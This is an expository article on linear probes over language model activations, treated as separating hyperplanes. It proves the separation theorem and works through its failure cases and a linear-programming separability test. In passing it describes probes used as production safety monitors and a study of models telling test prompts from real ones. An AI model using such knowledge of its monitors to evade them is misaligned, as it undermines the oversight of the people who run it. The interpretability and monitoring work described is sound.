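# Linear probes as separating hyperplanes: when a hyperplane that separates a concept in model activations must exist, and when it need not

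## Linear probes, concepts and the sets they are meant to separate

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a neural network to predict whether an input has some property, such as whether an email is spam. The probe acts as a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, through the space of these numbers, with the inputs that have the property on one side and all other inputs on the other. A hyperplane is a straight line in two dimensions and a plane in three, but the internal numbers of a large language model need a space of thousands of dimensions. The hyperplane separation theorem, which goes back to Hermann Minkowski, gives conditions under which a hyperplane must lie between two sets of points. The conditions concern the shape of the sets (whether they are convex) and their extent and edges (whether they are closed, open or compact).

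### Activations and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, which is a list of d numbers and therefore a point in d-dimensional space. Activations carry a great deal of information about the text, but people cannot read it directly from the raw numbers (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A probe extracts one small piece of that information.

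It consists of d weights, written together as w, and one further number b. For an activation x it computes the score

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and classifies the concept as present when the score is above zero. A concept, in this setting, is any property that an input either has or lacks. The activations of inputs that have it make up the concept set, and the activations of inputs that lack it make up the rest set.

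The spam example comes from Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They ran emails through Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, and recorded the activations after layer 20. An email has many tokens and therefore many activations, so they reduced these to one vector per email, in one variant by averaging them and in another by keeping only the last. A fitting routine then chose w and b from the vectors and their labels, adjusting only these d + 1 numbers and leaving the model's weights unchanged. The researchers tested the probe on emails outside the training sample.

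The usual routine is logistic regression. It turns a score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which exceeds one half exactly when s exceeds zero, and looks for the w and b that make the labels in the sample most probable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which applies probes to the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, minimises

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

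where N is the number of sentences, yᵢ is the label of sentence i (1 or 0) and pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to label 1. The last term keeps w short, and the researchers choose α by trying values on separate data.

A support vector machine replaces the logarithms with the hinge loss. An activation adds nothing to the loss if it lies on the correct side of the hyperplane with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. Any other activation adds an amount proportional to how far its score falls short. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses this loss. The two methods can produce different hyperplanes from the same sample, though each yields a single w and b.

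### Why researchers fit them

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image classifiers. They took ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the ImageNet classes, and trained separate probes at many depths to predict those same classes. Each probe computes one score per class and picks the highest, so the boundary between any two classes lies on the hyperplane where their scores are equal. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. On validation images, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 77% about halfway through the network and 31% at the last block.

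Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Each probe measures how well hyperplanes separate the classes at that point. A layer computes only from the output of earlier layers, so a deep layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than the pixels did. The probes' error fell with depth because the network rearranged the information until hyperplanes could separate classes that had been intermingled. A layer where a probe scores poorly may still contain the information in some other arrangement.

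Companies now run probes on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter against harmful requests to Anthropic's model Claude in which a linear probe is the first stage. The probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger combination of classifiers. It adds very little computation because the model already has to compute the activations to answer. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation for the whole system.

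Google DeepMind uses probes to detect cyberattack requests in Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe several designs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The linear one averages w·x over all tokens of a prompt. This equals w·x for the averaged activation, so the boundary is still a hyperplane, now in the space of averaged activations. They also compare the probability p with an adjustable threshold τ instead of one half. This shifts the hyperplane without rotating it, since p > τ exactly when w·x + b > log(τ/(1 − τ)).

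Outside safety, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses probes to measure how much a text deals with environmental, social and governance matters. Much of this work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which Park, Choe and Veitch describe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. If a concept has a direction, a probe's w is a natural estimate of it. But having a direction does not guarantee that a hyperplane separates the concept, because activations can shift along w when the concept is present and still overlap with those of inputs that lack it.

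Such overlap is common in practice. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested whether the activations of six open models distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts. They built a probe direction w from 16 pairs of short contrasting prompts and measured how well it ordered other prompts using AUROC, the chance that a random real-use prompt scores higher than a random test prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Every model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer, and Heidari and colleagues call the two kinds of prompt linearly separable on that basis. Strict linear separability requires some direction with an AUROC of 1. A lower AUROC for this w means that no choice of b classifies every prompt correctly with it, but another w might.

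### Six activations in the plane

Suppose a model has d = 2, so each activation is a point in the plane. Three inputs with the concept have activations (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 4), and three inputs without it have activations (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Each group of points forms the corners of a triangle, and the two triangles are well apart.

We can find a line between them using two points at which the triangles come closest, (3, 3) and (1, 1). The vector from the second to the first is (2, 2). Only its direction matters, so we can use w = (1, 1). The line should pass through the midpoint (2, 2), where the score must be zero, so 2 + 2 + b = 0 and b = −4. The probe therefore computes x₁ + x₂ − 4. Its scores are 2, 2 and 5 on the concept set and −2, −2 and −3 on the rest set, so it classifies all six activations correctly. The distance from the line to an activation is the absolute score divided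 by the length of w, which for the nearest activations is 2/√2, or about 1.41. That distance is the margin, and no other line between the triangles has a larger one.

Many other lines separate the six points. The vertical line x₁ = 2.5, with w = (1, 0) and b = −2.5, has a margin of 0.5. For a third line, w points from the mean of the rest set to the mean of the concept set, a method that *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses alongside logistic regression. The means here are (1, 2/3) and (4, 3), so w has the direction (9, 7), and the line through their midpoint has a margin of about 1.11.

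Without the penalty on w, the logistic regression loss has no minimum on these data. With w = (1, 1) and b = −4, the average loss is 0.094. Doubling w and b leaves the line where it is and lowers the loss to 0.013, and further doubling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Marks and Tegmark note that on separable data logistic regression approaches the separator with the largest margin, which here is x₁ + x₂ = 4. They consider this a weakness for finding the concept's own direction, because the method tilts w to compensate for other features that vary in the sample. The tilt does not matter for existence, since any separating line is enough to show that one exists.

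### Half-spaces, convex sets and edges

In d dimensions, a hyperplane is the set of points x with w·x = c, for some nonzero vector w. For a probe, c = −b. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points to the side where scores are positive. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named this vector the concept activation vector. The hyperplane divides the space into two half-spaces. A half-space is closed if it includes the hyperplane and open if it does not.

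A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A filled disc is convex, but a ring is not, and neither is a crescent, because the segment between its tips runs outside it. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. If the points are nails in a board, their hull is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them all, including the band itself. The hull consists of all weighted averages λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ of the points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The hull of the three concept activations above is the filled triangle with those corners.

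Half-spaces are convex because the score of a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. For example, the three concept activations have scores 2, 2 and 5, which average to 3, and the average of the activations, (4, 3), also has score 4 + 3 − 4 = 3. So if a probe gives every activation in a group a positive score, it also gives a positive score to every point in the group's convex hull, whether or not any input produces that point.

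Whether two sets are open, closed or compact determines how cleanly a hyperplane can separate them when they come very near each other. A set is open if every point in it is the centre of some ball that lies entirely within the set. The interior of a disc, without the rim, is open, because a smaller disc fits around any point in it, however near the rim. A set is closed if it contains all its limit points, which are the points that its members approach arbitrarily closely. A disc with its rim is closed, and a disc with only half its rim is neither open nor closed. A set is bounded if some ball contains it, and in finite dimension a set is compact if it is both closed and bounded. The disc with its rim is therefore compact, but a closed half-plane is not, because it is unbounded.

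### Which points count as a concept's activations

The phrase "the activations of a concept" can mean the activations of the labelled sample, those of all possible inputs, or a region of the whole space. A concept in a given model can have a separating hyperplane under one meaning but not another.

The probe is fitted to a labelled sample, so the choice of examples affects the result. Kim and colleagues define a concept by a set of examples that a person picks, in some experiments only 30 images from a search engine, and compare them with random images. *FastCAV* (2025) follows them in treating a concept as learned at a layer if its images separate from random ones there. The random images may include a few with stripes even when the concept is "striped". Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked, which removes the cases where the two sets would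 most plausibly mix.

The activations of all possible inputs form a far larger collection, which no one can list. This collection matters to a company that screens messages it has not yet seen. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise poorly to long ones. Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for true and false statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". Within each form, the true statements separated from the false, but in opposite directions, so a w that works for one form tends to misclassify the other. A different hyperplane might still separate true from false statements across both forms.

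A region of the space also includes points that no input produces. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors holds that natural concepts are convex regions, and *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) formalizes this by requiring that any point between two instances of a concept also be an instance. Whether a neural network's concepts are convex is an empirical question. Regions matter in practice because researchers sometimes alter activations directly. Heidari and colleagues added multiples of their probe direction to activations while the models were generating text, and the resulting points need not be the activations of any text.

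In the six-point example, the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 separates the sample. Suppose that an email outside the sample lacks the concept and has the activation (4, 3). That point is the average of the three concept activations, so it lies on the positive side of any line that has all three on that side, and no line separates the two sets once this email is included. Or suppose that the concept's region is the disc of radius 2 around (4, 3), which contains the three concept activations and none of the others, and that the region without the concept is everything outside the disc. No line separates these regions, because every line has points outside the disc on both sides.

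A hyperplane that separates two regions also separates any activations inside them, and one that separates the activations of all possible inputs also separates every correctly labelled sample. But a hyperplane that separates a sample may not separate the larger sets, and there may be no hyperplane that does. To conclude that a separating hyperplane exists without having found one, a researcher needs to know facts about the concept set and the rest set that guarantee it.

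## What the separation theorem guarantees for closed, compact and open sets

The hyperplane separation theorem guarantees that if two nonempty convex sets in d-dimensional space have no point in common, some hyperplane has one of them on each side. Whether the sets can touch that hyperplane depends on whether they are open, closed or compact. Let A be the concept set and R the rest set, with a a point in A and r a point in R.

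### Grades of separation

A hyperplane weakly separates two sets if they lie in opposite closed half-spaces. There is then a nonzero vector w and a number c with

w·a ≥ c for every a in A, and w·r ≤ c for every r in R.

Points of both sets may lie on the hyperplane, where they all have the same score, so a probe with this w and c cannot distinguish them. Border (2019), in *Separation theorems*, notes that weak separation alone is not very interesting, since a hyperplane that contains a whole set weakly separates that set from itself. Proper separation rules this out by requiring at least one point of the two sets to lie off the hyperplane.

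A perfect probe requires one of the sets to avoid the hyperplane. If the concept set avoids it, then w·a > c for every concept point a and w·r ≤ c for every rest point r. The probe with b = −c then makes no errors, because it counts a score of zero as "absent". If only the rest set avoids the hyperplane, the probe has to count zero as "present". Soltan (2021), in *Support and separation properties of convex sets in finite dimension*, calls separation where one set avoids the hyperplane strict separation of that set from the other.

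A vector w gives a perfect probe, for some choice of c, exactly when w·a > w·r for every concept activation a and every rest activation r. Given this ordering, let c be the largest number that w·a never falls below. Then w·r never exceeds c. If some concept activation has w·a = c, every rest activation has w·r < c, so the rest set avoids the hyperplane. Otherwise, the concept set avoids it.

Strict separation requires both sets to avoid the hyperplane, so that w·a > c > w·r for all points a and r. The values w·a and w·r may still come arbitrarily close to c. Separation with a gap, which Soltan and Border both call strong separation, rules this out by requiring two numbers c₁ < c₂ with w·r ≤ c₁ and w·a ≥ c₂ for all points. This leaves an empty slab of width (c₂ − c₁)/‖w‖ between two parallel hyperplanes.

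Intervals on a line illustrate all four grades. When d = 1, a hyperplane is a single number c. A square bracket means the interval includes that endpoint, and a round bracket means it does not.

| Rest set | Concept set | Best separation available |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [1, 2] | weak, at c = 1 |
| [0, 1] | (1, 2] | perfect probe, at c = 1 |
| [0, 1) | (1, 2] | strict, at c = 1 |
| [0, 1] | [2, 3] | with a gap of width 1 |

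### The theorem case by case

For disjoint, nonempty, convex sets A and R in d-dimensional space, the theorem has four versions.

| Further condition | Guarantee | What some probe can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| none | weak separation | no errors, except possibly at edge points of one set that lie on the hyperplane |
| one set is open | perfect probe | no errors, and no zero scores in the open set |
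| both sets are open | strict separation | no errors and no zero scores, though scores may come arbitrarily close to zero |
| both sets are closed and one is compact | separation with a gap | no errors, and every activation is at least a fixed distance from the hyperplane |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Two open squares one unit apart have a gap between them, although neither is closed. For convex sets, a gap exists exactly when the distance between the sets is positive, where the distance is the infimum of ‖a − r‖ over points a in one set and r in the other. Closedness and compactness matter because together they ensure that disjoint sets are a positive distance apart.

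According to Soltan's survey, Minkowski proved the theorem for convex bodies (compact convex sets with interior points) in three dimensions. He required only that their interiors be disjoint, so the bodies could touch. He did not use the term "separating plane", and Hermann Brunn later introduced the German word *Zwischenebene*, or "in-between plane". Tommy Bonnesen and Werner Fenchel stated the result for any finite number of dimensions in 1934.

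### Why a compact set leaves a gap

For a compact set A and a closed set R, the proof also constructs the separating hyperplane. *Separating Hyperplane Theorems* (Border, 2016) gives the proof in full.

The construction starts from a pair of points, a* in A and r* in R, that are as close together as any such pair can be. To find a*, let f(a) be the distance from a to R. Moving a changes f(a) by at most the distance moved, so f is continuous and reaches its minimum at some point a* of the compact set A. Only points of R within distance f(a*) + 1 of a* can be nearest to it. These points form a closed and bounded set, so one of them, r*, is nearest to a*. Since A and R are disjoint, a* and r* are different points.

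Now let w = a* − r*. This vector runs along the segment from r* to a*, so the hyperplanes w·x = w·a* and w·x = w·r* are perpendicular to the segment and pass through its two ends. The values differ by

w·a* − w·r* = w·w = ‖w‖² > 0.

It remains to show that neither set enters the space between the hyperplanes. Suppose that some r in R did, or lay even further over towards A, so that w·r > w·r*. Take a small step from r* towards r, to the point z = r* + λ(r − r*) with λ between 0 and 1. This point belongs to R because R is convex. Its squared distance from a* is

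‖a* − z‖² = ‖w‖² − 2λ w·(r − r*) + λ²‖r − r*‖².

The middle term lowers the distance in proportion to λ, while the last term raises it only in proportion to λ². So z is closer to a* than r* is whenever λ is smaller than 2w·(r − r*)/‖r − r*‖². But r* was the nearest point, so no such r exists. The same argument with the sets exchanged shows that w·a ≥ w·a* for every a in A.

A probe can place its hyperplane halfway between a* and r*, with c = (w·a* + w·r*)/2. In the six-point example above, the nearest points of the two triangles are (3, 3) and (1, 1), and this formula gives the line x₁ + x₂ = 4. The margin is half the distance between a* and r*. No empty slab between the sets can be wider than the full distance, because a* and r* lie on opposite sides of it. Soltan credits Achiya Dax with proving that, for any two convex sets at a positive distance, exactly one pair of parallel hyperplanes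 bounds a slab as wide as the distance between the sets.

The proof needs convexity for the step towards r. Let A be the disc of radius 1 around the origin and let R be all points at distance 2 or more from the origin. Both sets are closed and A is compact, but no line separates them. The points (1, 0) and (2, 0) are a nearest pair, and we can take r to be (−2, 0), on the far side of the disc. The segment from (2, 0) to r leaves R immediately, so the points on it that are closer to the disc are not in R and there is no contradiction.

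Even when there is a gap between the sets, w may have to be exact. Let A be the disc of radius 1 around (0, 3) and let R be the closed half-plane x₂ ≤ 0. The gap has width 2, but (0, 1) is the only direction that works. If fitting produced w = (0.01, 1) instead, the activation (1000, 0) in R would have the value 10, while no point of A would exceed about 4.

If both sets are compact, a small enough error in w leaves them separated. Suppose that all points of both sets lie within distance M of the origin, that w has length 1 and that the gap has width g. Replacing w by another vector w′ changes each value by at most ‖w′ − w‖M, so w′ still separates the sets if ‖w′ − w‖ < g/(2M). For the two triangles, g is 2.83 and M is 6.40, so any unit vector within about 0.22 of the best one also separates them, which allows a rotation of almost 13 degrees.

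### From compact sets to all convex sets

The general version follows by approximating A and R from the inside with compact sets. Some sequence of points a₁, a₂, … in A comes arbitrarily close to every point of A, and R has a similar sequence r₁, r₂, …. Let Aₙ and Rₙ be the convex hulls of the first n points of each sequence. Both hulls are compact. Since A and R are convex, Aₙ lies in A and Rₙ lies in R, so the hulls are disjoint. By the compact case, for each n there is a unit vector wₙ and a number cₙ such that wₙ·a > cₙ for every a in Aₙ and wₙ·r < cₙ for every r in Rₙ.

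These hyperplanes may not converge as n grows. But the unit vectors in d dimensions form a compact set, so some subsequence of the wₙ converges to a unit vector w. The numbers cₙ are bounded because they lie between wₙ·r₁ and wₙ·a₁, so a further subsequence of them converges to some c.

Each point aᵢ belongs to Aₙ for every n ≥ i, so wₙ·aᵢ > cₙ for those n, and in the limit w·aᵢ ≥ c. Since the points aᵢ come arbitrarily close to every point of A, w·a ≥ c throughout A. The same argument gives w·r ≤ c throughout R. The limit can turn a strict inequality into an equality, just as the positive numbers 1/n converge to zero, so the general version guarantees only weak separation.

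Minkowski handled touching bodies in a similar way. He shrank one of them slightly towards a point in its interior, which made the two disjoint, and used the nearest-pair argument to find a plane between them. He then took a limit of these planes as the shrunken body grew back to full size.

An open set contains no point of a hyperplane that weakly separates it from another set. Suppose that A is open and some a in A has w·a = c. Then A also contains a − εw for small enough ε > 0. But w·(a − εw) = c − ε‖w‖² < c, which contradicts the weak separation. Hence w·a > c throughout A, and a perfect probe exists. If R is also open, then w·r < c throughout R by the same argument, and the separation is strict.

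Another way to organise these results, which Soltan uses, is to replace the two sets by one. Let D be the set of all differences a − r. It is convex if A and R are, and w·a > w·r is the same statement as w·(a − r) > 0, so the question is how D lies relative to the origin:

- Weak separation is possible exactly when the origin is not an interior point of D.
- A perfect probe exists exactly when some hyperplane through the origin misses D.
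- A gap exists exactly when the origin is neither in D nor a limit point of D.

In the compact case, a* − r* is the shortest vector in D. Soltan also lists disjoint interiors as a condition equivalent to weak separation. The equivalence holds for sets with interior points, such as Minkowski's bodies, but fails for two line segments that cross in the plane, because they have no interior points and no line separates them.

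### Supporting hyperplanes

A hyperplane supports a convex set at a boundary point if it passes through that point and has the whole set on one side, as a tangent line to a disc does. The supporting hyperplane theorem guarantees at least one such hyperplane at every boundary point, and there are many at a corner. The proof uses the same two steps. Some sequence of points outside the set's closure converges to the boundary point. Because a single point is compact, the compact case gives a hyperplane separating each of these points from the closure, and a limit of these hyperplanes supports the set. Minkowski proved the theorem for convex bodies, and Brunn proved a converse, that a compact set with interior points is convex if it has a supporting hyperplane at every boundary point.

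Changing b while keeping w fixed slides a probe's hyperplane along w. If the concept set is compact and convex, the hyperplane can slide until it just touches the set, where it becomes a supporting hyperplane. Two sets have a gap in the direction w if there is space between the supporting hyperplanes on their facing sides.

A closed convex set is also the intersection of all the closed half-spaces that contain it, as Border proves from the compact case. So if a concept occupies a closed convex region, then for each activation outside it, some hyperplane separates that activation from the region with a gap. No single line separates the disc of radius 2 around (4, 3) from everything outside it, but each outside point has its own separating line, and the disc is the intersection of infinitely many half-planes. A single line can separate the disc from all the outside activations only if it also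 separates the disc from their convex hull.

### Where each guarantee stops

None of these guarantees extends to the next stronger grade of separation. Two disjoint closed convex sets may not be even strictly separable if neither is compact. Let A be the region on and above the curve x₂ = 1/x₁ for positive x₁, and let R be the closed lower half-plane x₂ ≤ 0. Both are closed and convex, and they share no point. Since R contains the whole horizontal axis, w·r can be bounded on one side over R only if the first component of w is zero. So w must be a multiple of (0, 1), and w·x is x₂ up to scaling.

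On R, x₂ reaches 0. On A it is always positive, but it falls towards 0 along the points (n, 1/n). The only possible threshold is therefore c = 0, and strict separation fails because the line x₂ = 0 contains points of R. A perfect probe still exists, since x₂ > 0 holds everywhere on A and nowhere on R. Border gives the same example with the horizontal axis alone in place of the half-plane. The proof's search for a nearest pair of points fails here because the distance from (n, 1/n) to R keeps shrinking as n grows and never reaches a minimum.

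Replacing R with the region on and below the curve x₂ = −1/x₁ for positive x₁ restores strict separation, because neither region touches the horizontal axis. But there is still no gap between the regions, since the points (n, 1/n) and (n, −1/n) are only 2/n apart, and this distance shrinks to zero as n grows. Removing the curves makes both regions open and leaves the distance between them at zero, so two open sets need not have a gap either. A separating probe makes no errors on such sets, but activations of both kinds lie arbitrarily close to its hyperplane.

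Victor Klee proved in 1956 that some hyperplane strictly separates two disjoint closed convex sets, even unbounded ones, if neither has a half-line in its boundary. The regions beyond the two curves satisfy this condition, and the half-plane does not. Soltan also gives a condition weaker than compactness that guarantees a nearest pair of points, and therefore a gap, between two disjoint closed convex sets. The condition is that the sets do not both extend forever in any one direction. For example, the region x₂ ≥ x₁² + 1 extends forever only straight upwards. The lower half-plane does not extend upwards, so a nearest pair exists, and the gap is 1.

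Compactness of one set does not guarantee strict separation if the other set is not closed. Let R be the closed square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let A be the open square immediately to its right, where x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between 0 and 1. A does not include its left edge, so the squares are disjoint. But A comes arbitrarily close to every point on the right edge of R, so any separating line must contain that edge and can only be x₁ = 1. This line gives a perfect probe because A is open, but the separation is not strict because the line contains points of R.

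If two disjoint sets are only known to be convex, there may be no probe that classifies every point correctly. Let A be the open upper half-plane together with the positive half of the horizontal axis, and let R be the rest of the plane, which is the open lower half-plane together with the origin and the negative half of the axis. The segment between any two points of the same set stays in that set, so both sets are convex. Neither is open or closed. The only line that weakly separates them is the horizontal axis, which contains (1, 0) from A and (−1, 0) from R. A probe with this boundary gives both points a score of 0. Whichever class it assigns to that score, it misclassifies infinitely many points.

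A second score settles these ties. An activation belongs to A if x₂ is positive, or if x₂ is zero and x₁ is positive. Juan Enrique Martínez-Legaz and Ivan Singer proved that a similar rule exists for any two disjoint convex sets in d dimensions. There are d perpendicular directions for which every point of one set ranks above every point of the other when points are compared along the first direction, then along the next if they tie, and so on. Linear scores can therefore always distinguish disjoint convex sets, though one score may not be enough.

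### Concepts confined to a subspace

Suppose d = 3 and the activations of a concept form a disc in the horizontal plane x₃ = 0. Even without its rim, this disc is not open in three-dimensional space, because every ball around one of its points contains points slightly above and below the plane, which are not in the disc. In general, a nonempty set confined to a subspace of fewer than d dimensions has no interior points in the full space, so it is not open there.

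The argument for open sets took a small step from a in the direction −w and relied on that step staying inside A. If A lies in a hyperplane perpendicular to w, any such step leaves A, however small, so the argument no longer guarantees a perfect probe.

A disc and a segment in the plane show the failure. Let R be the closed disc of radius 1 around the origin, and let A be the segment of points (1, x₂) with 0 < x₂ < 1. The segment lies on the tangent line x₁ = 1 but excludes the endpoint (1, 0), where that line touches the disc. Any separating line must pass through (1, 0), because that point is in R and points of A come arbitrarily close to it. The only line through (1, 0) with the disc on one side is the tangent, which contains all of A. The probe therefore gives every concept activation the same value as the rest activation (1, 0), so no perfect probe exists, even though R is compact.

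This example depends on the disc's curved edge. If R is instead the rectangle with corners (−1, −1), (1, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the line can tilt around the corner (1, 0). With w = (1, 1), w · x is at most 1 on the rectangle and equals 1 + x₂, which is greater than 1, on the segment. Soltan's survey includes a general theorem for the case where one set is a polyhedron, an intersection of finitely many closed half-spaces. The convex hull of finitely many activations is a polyhedron.

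The relative interior is the useful notion for sets in subspaces. A point is in a set's relative interior if the part of some small ball around it that falls within the smallest flat space containing the set lies in the set. For the horizontal disc, that space is the plane x₃ = 0, and the relative interior is the disc without its rim. For the segment, it is the segment without its endpoints. Border shows that a hyperplane properly separates two nonempty convex sets exactly when their relative interiors share no point.

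This explains the first row of the table of guarantees. Disjoint sets have disjoint relative interiors, so some hyperplane properly separates them, and at least one of the sets does not lie entirely on it. The relative interior of that set does not meet the hyperplane. If it did, the set would have points on both sides of the hyperplane, which separation rules out. A probe can therefore classify this relative interior and all of the other set correctly, and can err only at edge points on the hyperplane. In the example of the disc and the segment, a probe that assigns all points with x₁ < 1 to the disc misclassifies only (1, 0).

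If A and R lie in the same subspace, the extra dimensions don't affect the guarantee. The theorem applies within the subspace, where A may well be open, and the vector w found there also defines a hyperplane of the full space. The guarantee fails only when one set is open in a subspace and the other extends outside it, as the disc extends to one side of the tangent line.

### Finite and infinite dimension

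The general version of the theorem depends on activations having a finite number of coordinates. Its proof used the fact that the vectors of length 1 in d dimensions form a compact set. In a space with infinitely many dimensions they do not. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …) and so on have length 1 and are all √2 apart, so no subsequence of them converges. The normal vectors of the hyperplanes in the limiting argument might likewise have no convergent subsequence.

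Border gives an example in which a boundary point lacks even a supporting hyperplane. The space ℓ¹ consists of the infinite sequences whose absolute values have a finite sum, which is the sequence's length. Let K be the set of such sequences with no negative entries, and let x = (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …). Changing the sign of the nth entry moves x by only 2/2ⁿ but takes it out of K, so points outside K lie arbitrarily close to x, and x is on the boundary of K.

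A supporting hyperplane at x would need weights wₙ, not all zero, such that w·y ≥ w·x for every y in K. But every entry of x is positive, so slightly raising or lowering any one entry gives another point in K. If some wₙ were nonzero, changing the nth entry in the direction opposite to the sign of wₙ would give a y in K with w·y < w·x. Every weight must therefore be zero, so no supporting hyperplane exists at x. This cannot happen with only d entries, because the smallest of d positive numbers is positive, so a point whose entries are all positive has a ball around it inside the corresponding set and is not on the boundary.

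There are also disjoint closed convex sets in infinite-dimensional spaces that no closed hyperplane separates, even weakly. The Hahn–Banach theorem still guarantees that a closed hyperplane properly separates two disjoint convex sets if either set has an interior point. Border's *Separation and the Hahn–Banach theorem* describes a traditional way to prove such results using Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory that guarantees maximal objects exist without constructing them. The lemma yields two larger disjoint convex sets that contain the original ones and together fill the space, and the separating hyperplane lies along the boundary between them.

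The version with a gap needs no such extra assumption. Border uses the nearest-pair argument to prove it for any Hilbert space, a space with dot products and lengths that may have infinitely many dimensions. For probes, the weaker guarantees hold because the model's width is finite. These include weak separation for convex concept sets that are confined to subspaces and have no interior points.

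## The exact test for finitely many activations

A labelled sample contains finitely many activations, and a finite set of two or more points is never convex, because it lacks the points between its members. The separation theorem therefore applies to the convex hulls of the concept set and the rest set, not to the sets themselves. For finite samples, this gives an exact test: a perfect probe exists if and only if the two hulls share no point.

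### Why the hulls decide the question

Let the concept activations be a₁, …, a_m and the rest activations r₁, …, r_n. Suppose that a perfect probe exists, with w·aᵢ > c for every i and w·rⱼ ≤ c for every j. The score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores, so w·x > c at every point x of the concept hull and w·x ≤ c at every point x of the rest hull. The hulls therefore cannot share a point.

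For the converse, suppose the hulls are disjoint. Both are convex and bounded. To see that they are also closed, suppose a sequence of weighted averages of the aᵢ converges. Each list of weights consists of m numbers between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of the weights converges too, and the limiting weights produce the limit point. Both hulls are therefore compact, and the nearest-pair construction gives a hyperplane that separates them with a gap. *On the Separability of Stochastic Geometric Objects, with Applications* (2016) proves the criterion this way, with the hyperplane halfway between the nearest points of the two hulls.

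In a finite sample, a perfect probe, strict separation and separation with a gap are either all possible or all impossible. If w·aᵢ > c for each of finitely many activations aᵢ, the smallest of these values also exceeds c, so there is a gap between it and the largest w·rⱼ, which is at most c. Scores can get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, as they did along the curve x₂ = 1/x₁, only when there are infinitely many points.

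Weak separation does not guarantee a perfect probe. In the earlier example, the concept activations are (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 4), and the rest activations are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the rest activations also include (3.5, 2.5). This point is the midpoint of (3, 3) and (4, 2), so it lies on the edge of the concept triangle. The line x₁ + x₂ = 6 still weakly separates the two sets, but no perfect probe exists because their hulls touch at (3.5, 2.5).

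### A linear program and its certificate

Checking the criterion by constructing the hulls is impractical for activations with thousands of coordinates. Hajnal (2025), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, notes that the time needed to compute a hull can grow exponentially with the dimension. The usual test looks for the probe instead. Give each activation xᵢ the label yᵢ = 1 if it belongs to the concept set and yᵢ = −1 if it belongs to the rest set, and ask for w and b such that

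yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

The 1 in the inequalities sets the scale of w and b. If every activation's score has the correct sign and the smallest absolute score is m, dividing w and b by m makes the smallest absolute score 1 without moving the hyperplane. In the six-point example, the probe x₁ + x₂ − 4 has a smallest absolute score of 2, so w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −2 satisfy all six inequalities. If a perfect probe gives some rest activations a score of exactly zero, lowering b slightly before dividing makes those scores negative.

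Each inequality is linear in the d + 1 unknowns, so checking whether a solution exists is a linear program with no objective to optimise. Interior-point methods solve it in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

If no solution exists, there is a certificate that proves it. The certificate consists of nonnegative weights λᵢ on the concept activations and μⱼ on the rest activations, with each set of weights summing to 1, such that

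λ₁a₁ + … + λ_m a_m = μ₁r₁ + … + μ_n r_n.

The averages on the two sides of this equation are the same point, which lies in both hulls. If w and b satisfied the inequalities, the average on the left would have a score of at least 1 and the average on the right a score of at most −1, which is impossible for a single point. By Farkas' lemma, a basic result on systems of linear inequalities, either the probe or the certificate exists. *On the combinatorics of the 2-class classification problem* (2017) uses the lemma to derive this pair of alternatives.

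Anyone can check either answer without trusting the solver. They can check a probe by computing the score of every activation, and a certificate by computing two weighted averages and comparing them.

### The exclusive-or example

The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is present. Suppose that a model has d = 2 and writes each feature as a coordinate of 0 or 1. The concept activations are then (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the rest activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each hull is a diagonal of the unit square, and both diagonals have the midpoint (0.5, 0.5):

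½(0, 1) + ½(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) = ½(0, 0) + ½(1, 1).

These four weights of ½ are the certificate. For a probe with w = (w₁, w₂), the concept activations require w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The rest activations require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No w and b satisfy both. A line can classify at most three of the four points correctly.

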